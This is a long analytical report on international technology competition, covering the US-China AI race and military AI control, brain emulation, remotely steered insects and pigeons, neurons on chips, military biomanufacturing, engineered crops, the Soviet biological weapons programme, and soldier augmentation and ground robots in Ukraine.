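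Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This goes further than the understanding President Biden and Xi reached in November 2024, which covered only nuclear weapons. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports a more general call by Xi to keep AI under human control. A human who approves a list of a thousand targets in a minute might count as "involved", so the agreement's effect depends heavily on details the governments have not published.

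Neither side treats the talks as an end to the rivalry. Three days before the summit, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' ability to rent advanced chips in data centres abroad, and China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA* reports that Trump told the regional summit he opposed any "globalist" regulation of AI, while Xi urged cooperation against its risks. The two presidents expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

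An alert channel suits these conditions because it slows neither side down. Reliable news of an accident abroad would help both, just as rival airlines benefit from reading one another's crash reports. The channel would also show each side a little of what the other is doing, reducing the guesswork that helps sustain a race. A limit on the pace of development would be much harder to agree on, because each government would have to trust or inspect the other's laboratories.

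### Whether China is racing to general AI

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, argues in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that talk of a race to superintelligence goes well beyond the evidence of China's leaders' aims. He thinks such talk is itself dangerous because it makes safety rules and cooperation look like surrender. Rendall and colleagues reach a similar view more cautiously, writing that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence".

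Chinese policy gives them some support. The government's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 sets targets for using AI across industry, public services and daily life, which is closer to Ding's idea of spreading technology than to racing for a single breakthrough. China's chip purchases are also consistent with their view. Washington allows China to buy Nvidia's H200, a chip one tier below the best, under licence, but Bessent said China had ordered few because it was trying to build its own. If the Chinese government expected general AI in two years and thought everything depended on getting there first, it would probably buy every chip it could.

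The US-China commission and many American companies hold the opposing view, based first on the stated aims of Chinese laboratories. Liang Wenfeng, who founded DeepSeek, has said that its goal is AGI, and in September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, named artificial superintelligence as his company's ultimate aim. Chinese firms that rent foreign data centres also want more computing power than they can get at home. A country that refuses foreign chips may be preparing for a longer contest in which no rival can cut off its supply.

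Much of the disagreement is about whether "China" means its companies or its government. Several Chinese companies are trying to build general AI, but there is no good public evidence that the state has organised its economy around building it first. Much the same was true of the United States in late 2026. Its companies were racing and its president said that whoever won AI would win, but its government had not started the Manhattan Project that the commission wanted. If Americans judged China by its companies' ambitions and the United States by its government's budget, they would conclude that only China was racing.

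A state order pooling the country's best chips in one laboratory, or a large public budget for a single training run, would be firmer evidence, but neither has appeared. American officials still have reason to worry about missing the signs, since a secret programme of that kind might become visible only through its use of electricity and chips. Rendall and colleagues note that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, so two governments can look at the same laboratories and form very different beliefs about who is ahead.

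### How long a lead would last

The United States might cut its safety rules to stay ahead even if China were only following. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri accepts that national security matters but questions whether cutting safety rules would serve it. He rejects three assumptions behind the idea: that the lead lasts, that rules seriously slow innovation, and that going faster makes a country safer.

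Stanford's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months. The figures come from a website where people vote between the answers of two unnamed models. One argument is that if a lead disappears in about a year, it makes no sense to give up safeguards permanently for it.

The data stop in early 2025, and votes on chatbot answers may not detect the differences that matter most in research or hacking. More recent scores suggest a wider gap. In September 2026, the Chinese phone maker Xiaomi said its newest openly available model scored 46.3 on an index run by Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking company. Anthropic's best model scored 58 that month. The votes and the index are not comparable, and Chinese companies may have better models that they don't publish, but it is no longer safe to say that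 the lead has almost vanished.

Abiri relies mainly on environmental law to discuss the cost of rules. He credits emissions standards with helping to create the electric-car makers Tesla and BYD, and cites a review which found that environmental rules generally have small effects on competitiveness. The comparison only partly fits. A country's emissions standard binds every car sold there, including foreign ones, whereas an American rule about how companies train AI does not bind a laboratory in Hangzhou. The cost also depends on the rule. Reporting accidents costs a company little, but delaying each release by six months would cost a great deal.

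If the leading American company were eight months ahead and testing rules delayed it by two, it would still be six months ahead, with better-tested models. If the rules delayed it by ten months, it would fall two months behind. Abiri's argument is therefore stronger for keeping light rules than for adopting heavy ones.

One reply to his first point is that a lead of a few months might be enough if AI began to improve itself so quickly that the country in front gained a decisive advantage before anyone caught up. Rendall and colleagues take this possibility seriously but also report doubts. James Fearon, a political scientist, thinks that countermeasures could defeat an attempt to disarm a nuclear power even if the attacker had superintelligence, and others think spies would soon erase any advantage. Safety checks would also matter most during a period of very fast improvement, because engineers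 would have the least time to notice a mistake. A country that cut its checks to win the race could lose control of what it had built, which Rendall and colleagues count among the three dangers of a race, along with defeat by a rival and war.

### Minds or only capability

Companies and armies compete on abilities that buyers or generals can measure, such as how well a model writes software or how often a drone hits its target. Nobody can measure whether a system has experiences, so competition does not directly reward building a mind in that sense.

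Brain emulation, which means running a working copy of a brain on a computer, is the most literal way to build an artificial mind. Sandberg and Bostrom set out the steps in *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008). The process involves scanning the brain tissue in fine detail, turning the images into a model of the cells and their connections, and simulating that model. Biologists published the wiring of a tiny worm with 302 nerve cells in 1986, yet nobody has built a simulation that reproduces everything the worm does. A wiring diagram doesn't show how strongly each connection acts, or how it changes with experience. In 2024 scientists published the wiring of an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 139,000 nerve cells, and another team used it to predict which cells respond to the taste of sugar. A human brain has about 86 billion nerve cells, more than 600,000 times as many.

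If brain emulation worked, competition might reward it enormously. The economist Robin Hanson argues in *The Age of Em* (2016) that companies would copy a few exceptional workers as many times as they liked, and that the copies would push wages down until ordinary people could not compete. But a partly finished emulation does no useful work, whereas even a mediocre language model attracts customers, whose payments help fund a better one, so a company in a hurry will choose language models. Brain mapping therefore depends mainly on publicly funded science and charity, and there are few signs of a commercial race.

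Haste might not be a bad thing in brain emulation. Eckersley and Sandberg suggest in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* (2013) that early emulations would be safer than late ones because they would run on slower computers and change the world more gradually. Computers have become much faster since then, so some of that benefit may already be gone.

Companies have a stronger reason to make AI seem like a person. Firms such as Replika and Character.AI sell companions that remember their users and talk with apparent affection, which may keep people paying. The appearance is enough, because customers can't check whether the affection is real. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, warned in *We must build AI for people; not to be a person* (2025) that companies could soon build systems that convincingly seem conscious, and urged them not to.

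Governments can limit competition over humanlike AI without losing much in the wider AI race. China's rules on humanlike AI services took effect on 15 July 2026. Shortly before, the South China Morning Post reported that ByteDance and Alibaba would disable the humanlike agents that users could customise. A government racing desperately to develop every kind of AI would probably not have imposed these rules. Beijing gave up little by doing so, because AI companions for teenagers add nothing to a country's military power.

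Consciousness has no known military benefit either. An army wants a drone to find its target, survive jamming and obey orders, and feeling fear would not help it do any of these. If the drone could suffer, its owners might have duties towards it and perhaps face lawsuits. Hegseth spoke of "one-way attack systems" in the hundreds of thousands, and an army that expects to lose that many machines has good reason to prefer that they feel nothing.

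Competition could still produce conscious machines if consciousness came with an ability that armies and customers want. Some theories link consciousness to the way a brain shares information between its specialised parts, which may also help it plan and handle unfamiliar problems. Butlin, Long and colleagues (2023), in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence*, checked AI systems for features drawn from several such theories. They found no strong candidate for consciousness among the systems of the time, but no obvious technical barrier to building one with those features. If one of these theories is right, companies competing only for capability could build a conscious system by accident, and they would have little commercial reason to check.

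## Competition over engineered and hybrid organisms

Engineers who want a machine that can find its way through rubble can instead steer a live cockroach, which already climbs over bricks without software. Armies and investors are paying for steered animals, computers that contain living neurons, and microbes and crops with altered genes. Most of these projects are small and recent. The largest known effort to compete using engineered organisms was a secret Soviet weapons programme, which had almost no competition from the other side.

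### Steered insects and birds

SWARM Biotactics, a German company founded in 2024, straps electronic backpacks to Madagascar hissing cockroaches. Jacobs reports in *A German startup is turning cockroaches into cyborg spies* that electrodes on the antennae trigger the insect's natural navigation responses. Some insects carry cameras, and others radios or positioning equipment. Operators can steer a single insect, and the company is writing software to direct a group.

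In April 2026 the German armed forces published a video of cockroaches scouting a building at an army reconnaissance school. Soldiers usually have to approach a target to find out what is there, and Wiegold (2026), in *Kämpfen mit Kakerlaken*, reports that the insects are meant to look first. They would have an advantage over drones because they can crawl through smaller gaps.

SWARM says it has deployed insect swarms with NATO customers, including Germany. Army Recognition's *NATO Deploys German Programmable Cyborg Insect Swarms for Urban and Tunnel Reconnaissance* repeats this claim, but Wiegold describes the German work as first practical tests. *German Army to equip reconnaissance cockroaches with AI* (2026) reports that the company also intends to fit the insects with explosives, a plan the army's video does not mention.

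It is also unclear how long anyone can control one of these cockroaches, because insects get used to repeated electrical signals and respond less. Genbeta's *Crean cucarachas cyborg guiadas por IA* cites a separate laboratory study in which researchers kept control for three hours by adapting the signals, but warns against applying that figure to SWARM's system.

Private investors provide most of SWARM Biotactics' funding. RoboticsTomorrow's *SWARM Biotactics Raised €13M to Advance Bio-Robotics From Lab to Field* names venture funds from several countries. The company's chief executive, Stefan Wilhelm, has warned that China and Russia are also investing in military biorobotics and that the gap is closing quickly, according to Geekweek's *Żywe drony w służbie NATO*. He has an obvious interest in saying so, and the war in Ukraine would give Germany a reason to buy reconnaissance equipment even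 if Russia were not developing biorobots.

China's best-known project uses honeybees. Macao News' *Chinese scientists are turning bees into tiny reconnaissance drones* (2025) reports that Zhao Jieliang's team at the Beijing Institute of Technology built a 74-milligram controller, a third of the weight of earlier devices from Singapore. The bees obeyed nine commands out of ten. But they cannot scout for an army while they need a wire for power. A large enough battery weighs 600 milligrams, according to Oddity Central's *Scientists Create World’s First Cyborg Bee with Ultra-Light Brain Controller*. That is about six times the weight of a worker bee.

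Zhao's team describes its purpose differently in different papers. The 2025 bee paper lists urban combat and counterterrorism alongside disaster relief, and *Design of Flight Control System for Honeybee Based on EEG Stimulation* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues) also lists military operations. *Piezoelectric Energy Harvesting from the Thorax Vibration of Freely Flying Bees* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues) mentions rescue, environmental monitoring and surveys of dangerous areas. Scientists often choose which uses to list with readers and funders in mind, so a foreign analyst who saw only one of these papers could easily misjudge the team's aims.

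The Russian company Neiry implants electrodes in pigeons' brains. It first tested the birds in November 2025 and was taking orders for aerial photography a year later, according to Tom's Hardware's *Russian firm deploys brain-implanted pigeons as remote-controlled biodrones with cameras*. Ghoshal (2026), in *Living, breathing cyborg drones soar above battery & regulatory limits*, presents the birds as a way past two limits on ordinary drones, since pigeons don't need recharging and, Neiry says, don't need flight permits. UNIAN's *A Russian company has begun using pigeons as biodrones for aerial photography* gives a starting price of 300,000 roubles (about €3,300) per square kilometre.

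Neiry claims its birds have made more than 100 flights, including one of over ten hours, and can cover up to 500 kilometres a day. Nobody has independently confirmed these figures. Brandon Mack, a pigeon researcher in Munich, warned that regular flights of 400 kilometres could kill most birds. T-invariant's *Doves of the “Russkiy Mir”* (2026), an investigation by an outlet that Russian scientists founded, found no scientific papers describing Neiry's method in detail. It also found that the company had raised about a billion roubles ($13 million), including 360 million from a state-linked fund.

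Earlier attempts to control animals remotely give little reason to expect a military breakthrough. During the Cold War, the CIA put electrodes in the brains of six dogs, and American researchers have steered rats by remote control since 2002. Chinese scientists made pigeons take off, turn and hover on command before Neiry did. According to T-invariant, none of these experiments led to practical use. DARPA asked American scientists for insect cyborgs in 2006, but no American unit is known to use them.

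Governments have not spent as if they feared losing a race to develop steered animals. SWARM and Neiry have together raised less than $30 million, or about 0.05% of what the Pentagon requested for drones in 2026. Civilian researchers have also made progress without a military rival. TechRadar's *Giant cockroaches could soon crawl through collapsed buildings for rescue* describes insects that carry cameras and injectors to trapped people. In tests, the insects reached their targets 95% of the time.

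### Neurons grown on chips

Some engineers use neurons instead of whole animals. They grow the cells on an array of electrodes, which sends them signals and records their responses. The promised advantage is computing that uses very little electricity, since a human brain runs on about 20 watts.

In the best-known experiment, published in *Neuron*, Kagan and colleagues (2022) connected about 800,000 human or mouse neurons to a simplified version of the video game Pong. Their group included the Australian company Cortical Labs. Electrical signals indicated the ball's position, and the cells' activity moved the paddle. The cells received a predictable signal when the paddle hit the ball and an unpredictable one when it missed. Rallies grew longer within five minutes of play. The improvement was small, and other neuroscientists objected strongly to the paper's claim that the cells showed sentience.

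In 2025 Cortical Labs put a computer containing living human neurons on sale for about $35,000. FinalSpark, a Swiss company, rents researchers remote access to small balls of human brain tissue and says that biological processors could use a million times less power than digital ones. But keeping the cells warm, fed and sterile also uses energy, and they die within months. An ordinary chip can play Pong on very little power and needs none of this upkeep. For now, the more practical use is in medicine, where researchers can watch how a drug changes living human neurons.

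In-Q-Tel, the investment fund of the American intelligence agencies, joined a 2023 funding round for Cortical Labs, as did Horizons Ventures, the investment firm of the Hong Kong billionaire Li Ka-shing. The same year, an Australian national security programme granted about A$600,000 to Monash University researchers who work with the company. DARPA has also explored whether neural tissue could serve as a low-power processor. In 2024, a team at Tianjin University in China announced a robot controlled through brain tissue on a chip.

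So far, governments seem to be monitoring this field more than racing in it. The companies mostly compare their products with conventional chips, which improve quickly and attract hundreds of billions of dollars. A state that wants more computing power in the near term will buy those chips.

### Microbes as factories

Engineered microbes are much closer to routine military use. Drug companies have made insulin with engineered bacteria since the early 1980s, and the same basic approach can produce other chemicals. MilitarySpot compares the US Army's biomanufacturing plant, which has 1,000-litre steel vats, to a microbrewery. The plant's staff can switch products by putting a different microbe into the equipment, which conventional petrochemical plants cannot do.

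According to Mobility Engineering's *How Biomanufacturing Could Transform Defense Material Production*, the Pentagon has invested about $965 million in biomanufacturing since 2020, partly to rely less on foreign suppliers. FoodNavigator-USA's *US government spends hundreds of millions on biotech pilot plants* (2026) describes three plants where companies will be able to test their processes at larger scale. The one in Iowa should open in 2028 with 10,000-litre tanks.

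A contract from October 2026 shows how military and commercial motives mix. The Californian start-up Biosphere won $21 million to build a 20,000-litre reactor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Biosphere wins $21M Pentagon contract for a big bioreactor* (2026). The plant should produce about 100 tons of chemicals a year from late 2027. Biosphere's chief executive, Brian Heligman, mentioned explosives for missiles and a cement that could turn loose sand into a helicopter landing surface, but the contract may cover neither. He also said America's ability to compete with China depends partly on making its own materials.

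In this kind of rivalry, officials fear that a hostile country will stop selling an ingredient, which it could do even if it had no engineered microbes. If an imported chemical costs $20 a kilogram, a microbe-made domestic version costs $50, and the army needs 100,000 kilograms a year, the domestic version costs $3 million more each year. If losing the import would cost the army $60 million, the extra expense is worthwhile once the chance of losing it exceeds 5% a year. A commercial buyer with less to lose would choose the import.

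Price has been the main commercial problem. Amyris, an American company that made ingredients with engineered yeast, filed for bankruptcy in 2023, as did Zymergen, which designed microbes for industry. Defence contracts can keep this kind of work going because armies want small amounts of special chemicals and will pay more for a secure source. There is some evidence that these contracts also speed up development. In AgFunderNews' *Biosphere lands Pentagon funding to build portable “protein from air” bioreactors*, Heligman said that military money lets his company, Biosphere, try reactor designs that would be harder to fund commercially.

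That project is meant to feed soldiers food that microbes make from gases. Biofuels Digest's *Bioreactors, reporting for duty* gives a target of 2,800 calories a day for each of 18 soldiers, and later for 250. At about four calories per gram, 18 soldiers need roughly 13 kilograms of dry food a day, or 380 kilograms a month. On a month-long mission, the system would save weight only if the machine, its fuel and its supplies weighed less than that. Mann (2026), in *DEVCOM CBC Building the Future of On-Demand Logistics*, describes army engineers still working on a 3D-printed prototype of a field reactor.

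Armies also hope to use organisms as sensors, such as the bacteria that glow near landmines, and DARPA has funded research on whether sea creatures' behaviour could reveal submarines. The US Army is looking for biotechnology that can detect or defeat chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats through its $95 million VEDDER programme, according to Defence Blog's *U.S. Army launches $95 million biotech accelerator*. Fear of an enemy's weapons directly motivates this work, but a detector for a biological attack is useful whether or not the rival has an equally good one, so both sides could build them without either losing anything.

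### Engineered crops and pests

Farmers who grow genetically modified crops have the best-measured advantage in this field. *A Meta-Analysis of the Impacts of Genetically Modified Crops* (Klümper and Qaim, 2014) combined 147 studies and found that, on average, these crops raised yields by 22%, reduced the quantity of pesticide by 37% and raised farmers' profits by 68%. The effects varied widely by place and type of crop, but no army has comparable figures for any enhanced soldier.

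Seed companies pay for most of the development and earn the money back from farmers. Competition between them has led to espionage. In 2016 an American court sentenced Mo Hailong, who worked for a Chinese agricultural group, to three years in prison for his part in a plot to steal maize seed from fields in Iowa and elsewhere. His colleagues wanted the parent lines that DuPont Pioneer and Monsanto used to breed their best varieties. This kind of rivalry could slow research as well as speed it up, because a company that expects thieves to copy its seed has less reason to invest in developing it.

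China's government also has a strategic motive, because the country imports more than 80% of its soybeans, many of them from Brazil and the United States. In 2017 the state-owned company ChemChina bought Syngenta, a Swiss seed and pesticide firm, for $43 billion. But China began licensing companies to sell genetically modified maize and soybean seed only in late 2023, more than 25 years after American farmers started planting such crops, so fear of dependence alone was probably not enough to make the government act.

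Some scientists change pests instead of crops. The company Oxitec releases male mosquitoes with a gene that kills their female offspring, which reduces the number of biting insects. A gene drive would go further by making a gene spread through a wild population faster than normal inheritance allows. Gene drives are promoted mainly as a way to reduce malaria deaths, and charities pay for much of the work. In 2017 DARPA also announced $65 million for research on controlling and reversing gene editing, including gene drives. It said it wanted protection against accidents and misuse, so it was funding research that improved knowledge of gene drives partly to defend against hostile ones.

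### The Soviet biological weapons programme

In November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons. His advisers thought that nuclear weapons already deterred attacks, that biological weapons were unreliable, and that poorer countries might be tempted to copy them. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and came into force in 1975. It bans states from developing, producing or stockpiling such weapons but does not provide for routine inspections.

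The Soviet Union signed the convention and then expanded its programme. In the early 1970s it created Biopreparat, officially a civilian biotechnology organisation, which hid weapons research behind real work on medicines. At its peak, the whole programme employed as many as about 60,000 people by some estimates. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and President Yeltsin admitted the military's responsibility only in 1992.

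*The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (Leitenberg and Zilinskas, 2012), the fullest history of the programme, draws heavily on interviews with people who worked in it. Many of them believed that the Americans were also cheating on the Biological Weapons Convention. Ken Alibek, a deputy director of Biopreparat, later wrote that he had believed this until December 1991, when he toured American sites with a Soviet delegation and saw no offensive programme. He emigrated to the United States the following year.

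American intelligence may have encouraged the mistaken Soviet belief that the United States kept a secret biological weapons programme after 1969. Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat, wrote in 2000 that the United States had used double agents to feed Moscow false reports of such a programme. If he is right, the United States gave its rival a reason to build the weapons it had just renounced. Historians cannot tell how far these reports influenced Soviet leaders, because important Russian archives remain closed.

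The bureaucratic motives are easier to document. Stalin's support for Trofim Lysenko, who rejected genetics, had left Soviet biology far behind the West. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a leading biochemist and vice-president of the Academy of Sciences, helped persuade the leadership that molecular biology had military value. Weapons money then paid for laboratories, foreign equipment and careers that civilian biologists could not easily have obtained. The directors of institutes that benefited had little reason to tell the government that the programme was unnecessary.

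This case fits the security dilemma only in part, because for most of the period only the Soviet Union was competing. Soviet effort grew after the United States had stopped, and the belief at the third link of the chain, that a rival was pursuing the technology too, was false. The programme also brought no obvious strategic gain, since a weapon cannot deter an enemy who doesn't know about it, and Soviet nuclear weapons could already destroy any target that mattered. Institutional ambition probably explains much of why the work continued, but the officials who approved it needed a threat to justify it, and nobody in Moscow could prove that a secret American programme did not exist.

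### Insect Allies

DARPA's Insect Allies programme, which began in 2016, led to a smaller dispute about intentions. The agency paid American university teams to study whether insects could carry modified viruses to crops already growing in fields. The viruses would give the plants useful genes within a single season, so that a harvest might survive a drought or a new disease. Because breeders need years to produce a new variety, the defensive purpose is believable.

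In the *Science* article *Agricultural research, or a new bioweapon system?*, Reeves, Voeneky and colleagues (2018) questioned why DARPA's Insect Allies program needed insects. They argued that a farmer protecting a field could spray it and would prefer to know exactly which plants had changed, while insects are more useful to someone who doesn't control the field. They also pointed out that harming a crop is easier than improving it, so other countries might conclude that the United States was developing a weapon and breach the Biological Weapons Convention in response.

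DARPA replied that spraying requires equipment that farmers might not have in an emergency. It said the teams worked in secure, enclosed facilities, the programme included several safeguards against unwanted spread, and the universities could publish their results. Openness is good evidence of peaceful intent, since Biopreparat did not publish its weapons research. But it doesn't remove the problem Reeves and colleagues raised, because another state could use the published knowledge, and the American government could change its mind after the research had succeeded.

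The critics could make their case without proving a secret weapons plan, because past American and Soviet work on weapons against crops gave foreign defence ministries reason to worry. A civilian agency could have funded the same research on crop protection, with farmers among its advisers, and drawn less suspicion.

### Why intentions are hard to read

A missile silo has few uses besides launching missiles, but a fermentation tank can make beer, vaccines or a weapon. Studying a dangerous disease also takes many of the same skills whether the goal is to cure it or spread it. The Biological Weapons Convention allows work for protective and other peaceful purposes, so whether an experiment is legal can depend on why a government wants it.

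The overlap makes warning signs unreliable. Suppose 50 of 1,000 large laboratories hide weapons work, and some feature, such as strict secrecy, appears in 90% of those and 30% of the others. Inspectors would find it in 45 guilty laboratories and 285 innocent ones, so a laboratory with the feature would have only a 14% chance of hiding weapons work. If only 1% of innocent laboratories had the feature, the chance would be 83%.

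Living things also reproduce, so a state could destroy its stocks before an inspection and keep only small samples to grow more later. Inspectors therefore learn much less from counting stored material than they would from counting warheads. Even in Iraq, where UN inspectors had extraordinary powers after the 1991 Gulf War, the government admitted to an offensive biological programme only in 1995.

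In 1992 Russia, the United States and Britain agreed to let one another visit suspect sites, partly to settle doubts about what remained of the Soviet biological weapons programme. The visits stopped within a few years amid arguments over access, and Russia never opened its main military biological institutes. Negotiators then spent years on an inspection system for the whole Biological Weapons Convention. The United States rejected the draft in 2001. It argued that inspections would not catch cheats and would expose the secrets of defence programmes and drug companies, so commercial rivalry made it harder for military rivals to reassure one another.

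The same uncertainty surrounds Neiry's pigeons. The Week's *Russia's 'cyborg' spy pigeons* quotes the company's assurance that it makes every effort to keep them for civilian use. James Giordano, a Pentagon science adviser, believes such birds could in theory carry disease into enemy territory, according to the Jerusalem Post. Both may be sincere, and UNIAN, a Ukrainian agency with no reason to protect a Russian company, notes that there is no independent evidence of military use. To be certain, a Western defence planner would have to inspect the birds, the laboratory and the contracts, but Neiry has not even published its method.

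## How the three technologies replace or speed up one another

Progress in one of these technologies can make another poor value or raise demand for it. Cheap drones compete with pigeons that have electrodes in their brains and with enhanced infantrymen, but faster drones also give armies a reason to want faster people.

### Keeping up with machines

*Human Augmentation* (2021), written by the UK Ministry of Defence's doctrine centre with the German armed forces' planning office, makes the fullest case that soldiers need enhancement because war has become too fast for them. It argues that machines are outpacing people in several ways. Sensors and networks produce more data than a commander can absorb. Fighting has spread into cyberspace and the media, so a small local event can have strategic consequences almost at once. Missiles that fly a mile a second leave too little time for a person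 to decide alone.

The writers expect victory to go to whoever best combines people and machines. They don't conclude that machines should take over, because people still cope better with the unexpected. They argue that armies have concentrated on the machines, so augmentation is "the missing part of this puzzle". In the short term, sensors that read brain activity from outside the skull could show when a staff officer is overloaded. Later, brain interfaces might link everyone in a headquarters to one another and to AI.

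Fear of rivals is also a factor. The two generals who wrote the foreword warn that potential adversaries are already developing augmentation and will not follow the same ethical rules. Britain's Strategic Command (2021) suggested in a blog post about the paper that falling behind in augmentation could be even more dangerous than falling behind in cyber warfare.

The paper's caveats weaken the case for urgency. It is not official policy, and it acknowledges that people tend to exaggerate the field's potential. It rates brain interfaces and genetic changes as technically immature. For the near term, it expects "transformational gains" from managing soldiers' sleep and nutrition better, which would be worth doing whether or not an enemy had fast computers.

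Armies that use AI-controlled weapons often promise to keep a person "in the loop", approving each attack, or "on the loop", watching and able to intervene. In *Conclusion and derivations*, the closing chapter of the Austrian volume, Dengg (2025) thinks people will manage either role only with enhancement. If he is right, every promise of human control, including the one Bessent reported from the Trump–Xi summit, adds to the demand for enhanced officers. But an army could also keep control by having an unenhanced officer decide in advance where, when and at what a weapon may fire.

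### Whether faster reactions help

Military planners often divide a decision into observing, orienting (working out what the observations mean), deciding and acting. A brain interface might speed up observing and acting, but orienting and deciding depend on judgement.

Suppose a commander has five minutes to respond to a warning, and spends ten seconds reading it, ten seconds giving an order and the rest thinking. An interface that halved the reading and ordering time would save ten seconds, or about 3% of the total.

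Some tasks are too fast for any person. People take about a quarter of a second to react to a simple signal, and in that time a missile flying a mile a second covers a quarter of a mile. Halving a person's reaction time would cut that distance to an eighth of a mile, but a computer can respond in thousandths of a second. That is why, since about 1980, warships have carried guns that can fire at incoming missiles automatically.

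Faster reactions would help most in jobs between these extremes, such as flying aircraft or operating drones, where seconds matter and software still makes serious mistakes. The number of such jobs may shrink as software improves.

Favaro and Schwarz apply the question to nuclear weapons. After an American president orders a launch, the Pentagon sends an encrypted message, the crews check its codes, and five crew members turn their keys at the same time to fire a land-based missile. This can take as little as five minutes from the decision, or 15 for a submarine-launched missile.

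One imagined scenario adds brain interfaces at three points, including the president's military advisers and the launch crews. If the military advisers received data and AI recommendations directly, they might defer to the machine and leave the civilian advisers with little to do. Launch crews with interfaces could act sooner but would have less time to notice an error.

The last case is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer on duty in 1983 when a warning system reported incoming American missiles and labelled the alert highly reliable. He correctly judged it a false alarm. The system had mistaken sunlight reflected from clouds for missiles. Favaro and Schwarz ask whether he could have told the system's judgement from his own if it had reached him through an implant. This is speculation, because no current interface can put a recommendation into someone's mind. But Petrov needed time and a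 reason to doubt the computer, and quicker reactions would have given him neither. The British and German writers also cite Petrov as evidence that human judgement can be decisive.

A faster launch process could in principle leave more time for judgement. If enemy missiles will land in 25 minutes, cutting the launch time from 15 minutes to five gives the president 20 minutes to think instead of ten. But the enemy may see the faster process as preparation for a surprise attack and speed up its own, which would be a security dilemma.

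Favaro and Schwarz are more hopeful about sensors that monitor crews. During long alerts, missile crews have reported hallucinations, poor balance and slowed movements, and a sensor could show a commander when to relieve them. Like the RAF's Benzedrine, the sensors would reduce the decline in performance.

### Smarter people as an answer to AI

Some civilians also want enhancement because of AI. Elon Musk has presented Neuralink as a way for humans to keep up with AI, but a faster brain-computer connection doesn't make the brain better at judging what the computer produces.

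Another proposal is to make people clever enough to solve AI's safety problems. The blog post *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025), by a writer who works on human intelligence amplification (HIA), argues that extra intelligence should help safety more than it helps reckless development. It assumes that an AI with abilities beyond people's would kill everyone unless its builders got it right first time, and that nobody yet knows how to do so. People who only want to build a powerful AI can learn from failed attempts, but people who want to build a safe one can't learn from a fatal mistake, so they need better ideas in advance.

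The post also uses a "reversal test". If making people less intelligent would not reduce the danger, and today's level of intelligence is unlikely to be the best, then making them more intelligent would probably reduce it. The writer accepts that this is not a proof. The test also leaves out timing and who becomes more intelligent first, both of which matter in a race.

The main objection to amplification is that many of the additional clever people would build more powerful AI. Suppose that, of 100 such people, ten joined AI companies to do this and one worked on safety. Amplification would then reduce the danger only if that one person did more good than the other ten did harm. The writer replies that more intelligent researchers would see the danger more clearly, and that companies would find it harder to dismiss warnings from people who were obviously cleverer than their own staff. This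 may be true, but AI companies already employ many able people who know the arguments and carry on, and the writer admits that clever people can deceive themselves.

Time is a more serious problem. A child from an embryo selected in 2027 would probably not do research until about 2050. Even in Gan's main scenario, where a common rule stretches the most dangerous period of AI development to 69 months, a child conceived at the start would be about five at the end. Enhancing adults would avoid this wait, but no one knows how to raise a healthy adult's intelligence by a large amount, and each attempt might take months or years to assess.

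Advocates can reply that nobody knows when such an AI will arrive. Suppose it has the same chance of arriving each year, and amplified people need 25 years to become useful:

| Chance of arrival each year | Chance it has not arrived after 25 years |
|---|---|
| 5% | 28% |
| 10% | 7% |
| 20% | 0.4% |

There is a fair reason to start now if the first row is right, but almost none if the last row is. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, has suggested amplification as a way out if the world can first delay the most powerful AI. That plan depends on slowing AI development, but the people most worried about AI are often those who expect the most powerful systems soonest.

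### AI and biological design

AI can help biologists much sooner than better-educated or better-selected people can help develop AI. DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts a protein's shape from its chemical sequence. Working out the shape in a laboratory could take months or years. In the volume Dengg edited, Klerx notes that AI could speed up enhancement through drug discovery and that cognitively enhanced scientists could speed up AI development, but he doesn't estimate either effect.

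How much time AI saves depends on how long the work after the design takes. If a new drug takes 14 years, and AI cuts the search for a promising substance from an assumed four years to one, the drug still takes 11 years because it must still go through trials. A company designing a microbe can often test a new version in days or weeks, so a tool that suggests better designs could save a much larger share of its time. Embryo selection gains least, because nobody can check an embryo's score against the adult for about two decades.

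The AI race is likely to speed up work on engineered microbes more than work on enhanced people. It would do so even if no government cared about a rival's microbes, because AI and microbe engineering use much the same chips and methods.

### When a robot is better value

In his introduction to the Austrian volume, Dengg writes that armies short of soldiers can replace people with autonomous weapons or enhance the people they have. He concludes that enhancement's unsolved medical and technical problems make more automation likely in the medium term.

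Ukraine is replacing soldiers with machines on a large scale, mainly because it is short of people. *‘We don’t have infantry’* (Livingstone, 2026) describes an outnumbered army that increasingly relies on machines to hold its front line. According to Meanwhile in Ukraine's *Ukraine’s ground robots are becoming a manpower strategy* (2026), supply and evacuation missions by ground robots rose from 7,511 in January 2026 to 25,143 in August, an average increase of almost 19% a month. These robots are wheeled or tracked vehicles that soldiers mostly operate remotely.

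The figures need some caution. KATC's *Ukraine's ground robots now running 9,000 missions a month* reports that units earn credits for successful missions and can spend them on more robots, which gives them a reason to record every success. Some outlets describe the same monthly totals as including combat missions, so the robots' share of the fighting is unclear.

The strongest claim comes from one assault unit. Money.bg's *Армия от роботи дава нови сили на Украйна във войната на изтощение* reports that the unit's robots carried out 164 assault missions that would otherwise have needed 2,300 soldiers, and that the army expected half of those soldiers to be killed or wounded. That is about 14 soldiers and seven expected casualties per mission. The casualty figure is an estimate of what would have happened without the robots, so nobody can check it directly.

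The same article prices a robot at $10,000 to $30,000. That fits an Israeli report, Srugim's *צבא של רובוטים*, which says Ukraine contracted for about 25,000 ground vehicles in six months. The whole order also included drones and electronic warfare equipment and cost about $330 million, so the vehicles cost at most about $13,000 each.

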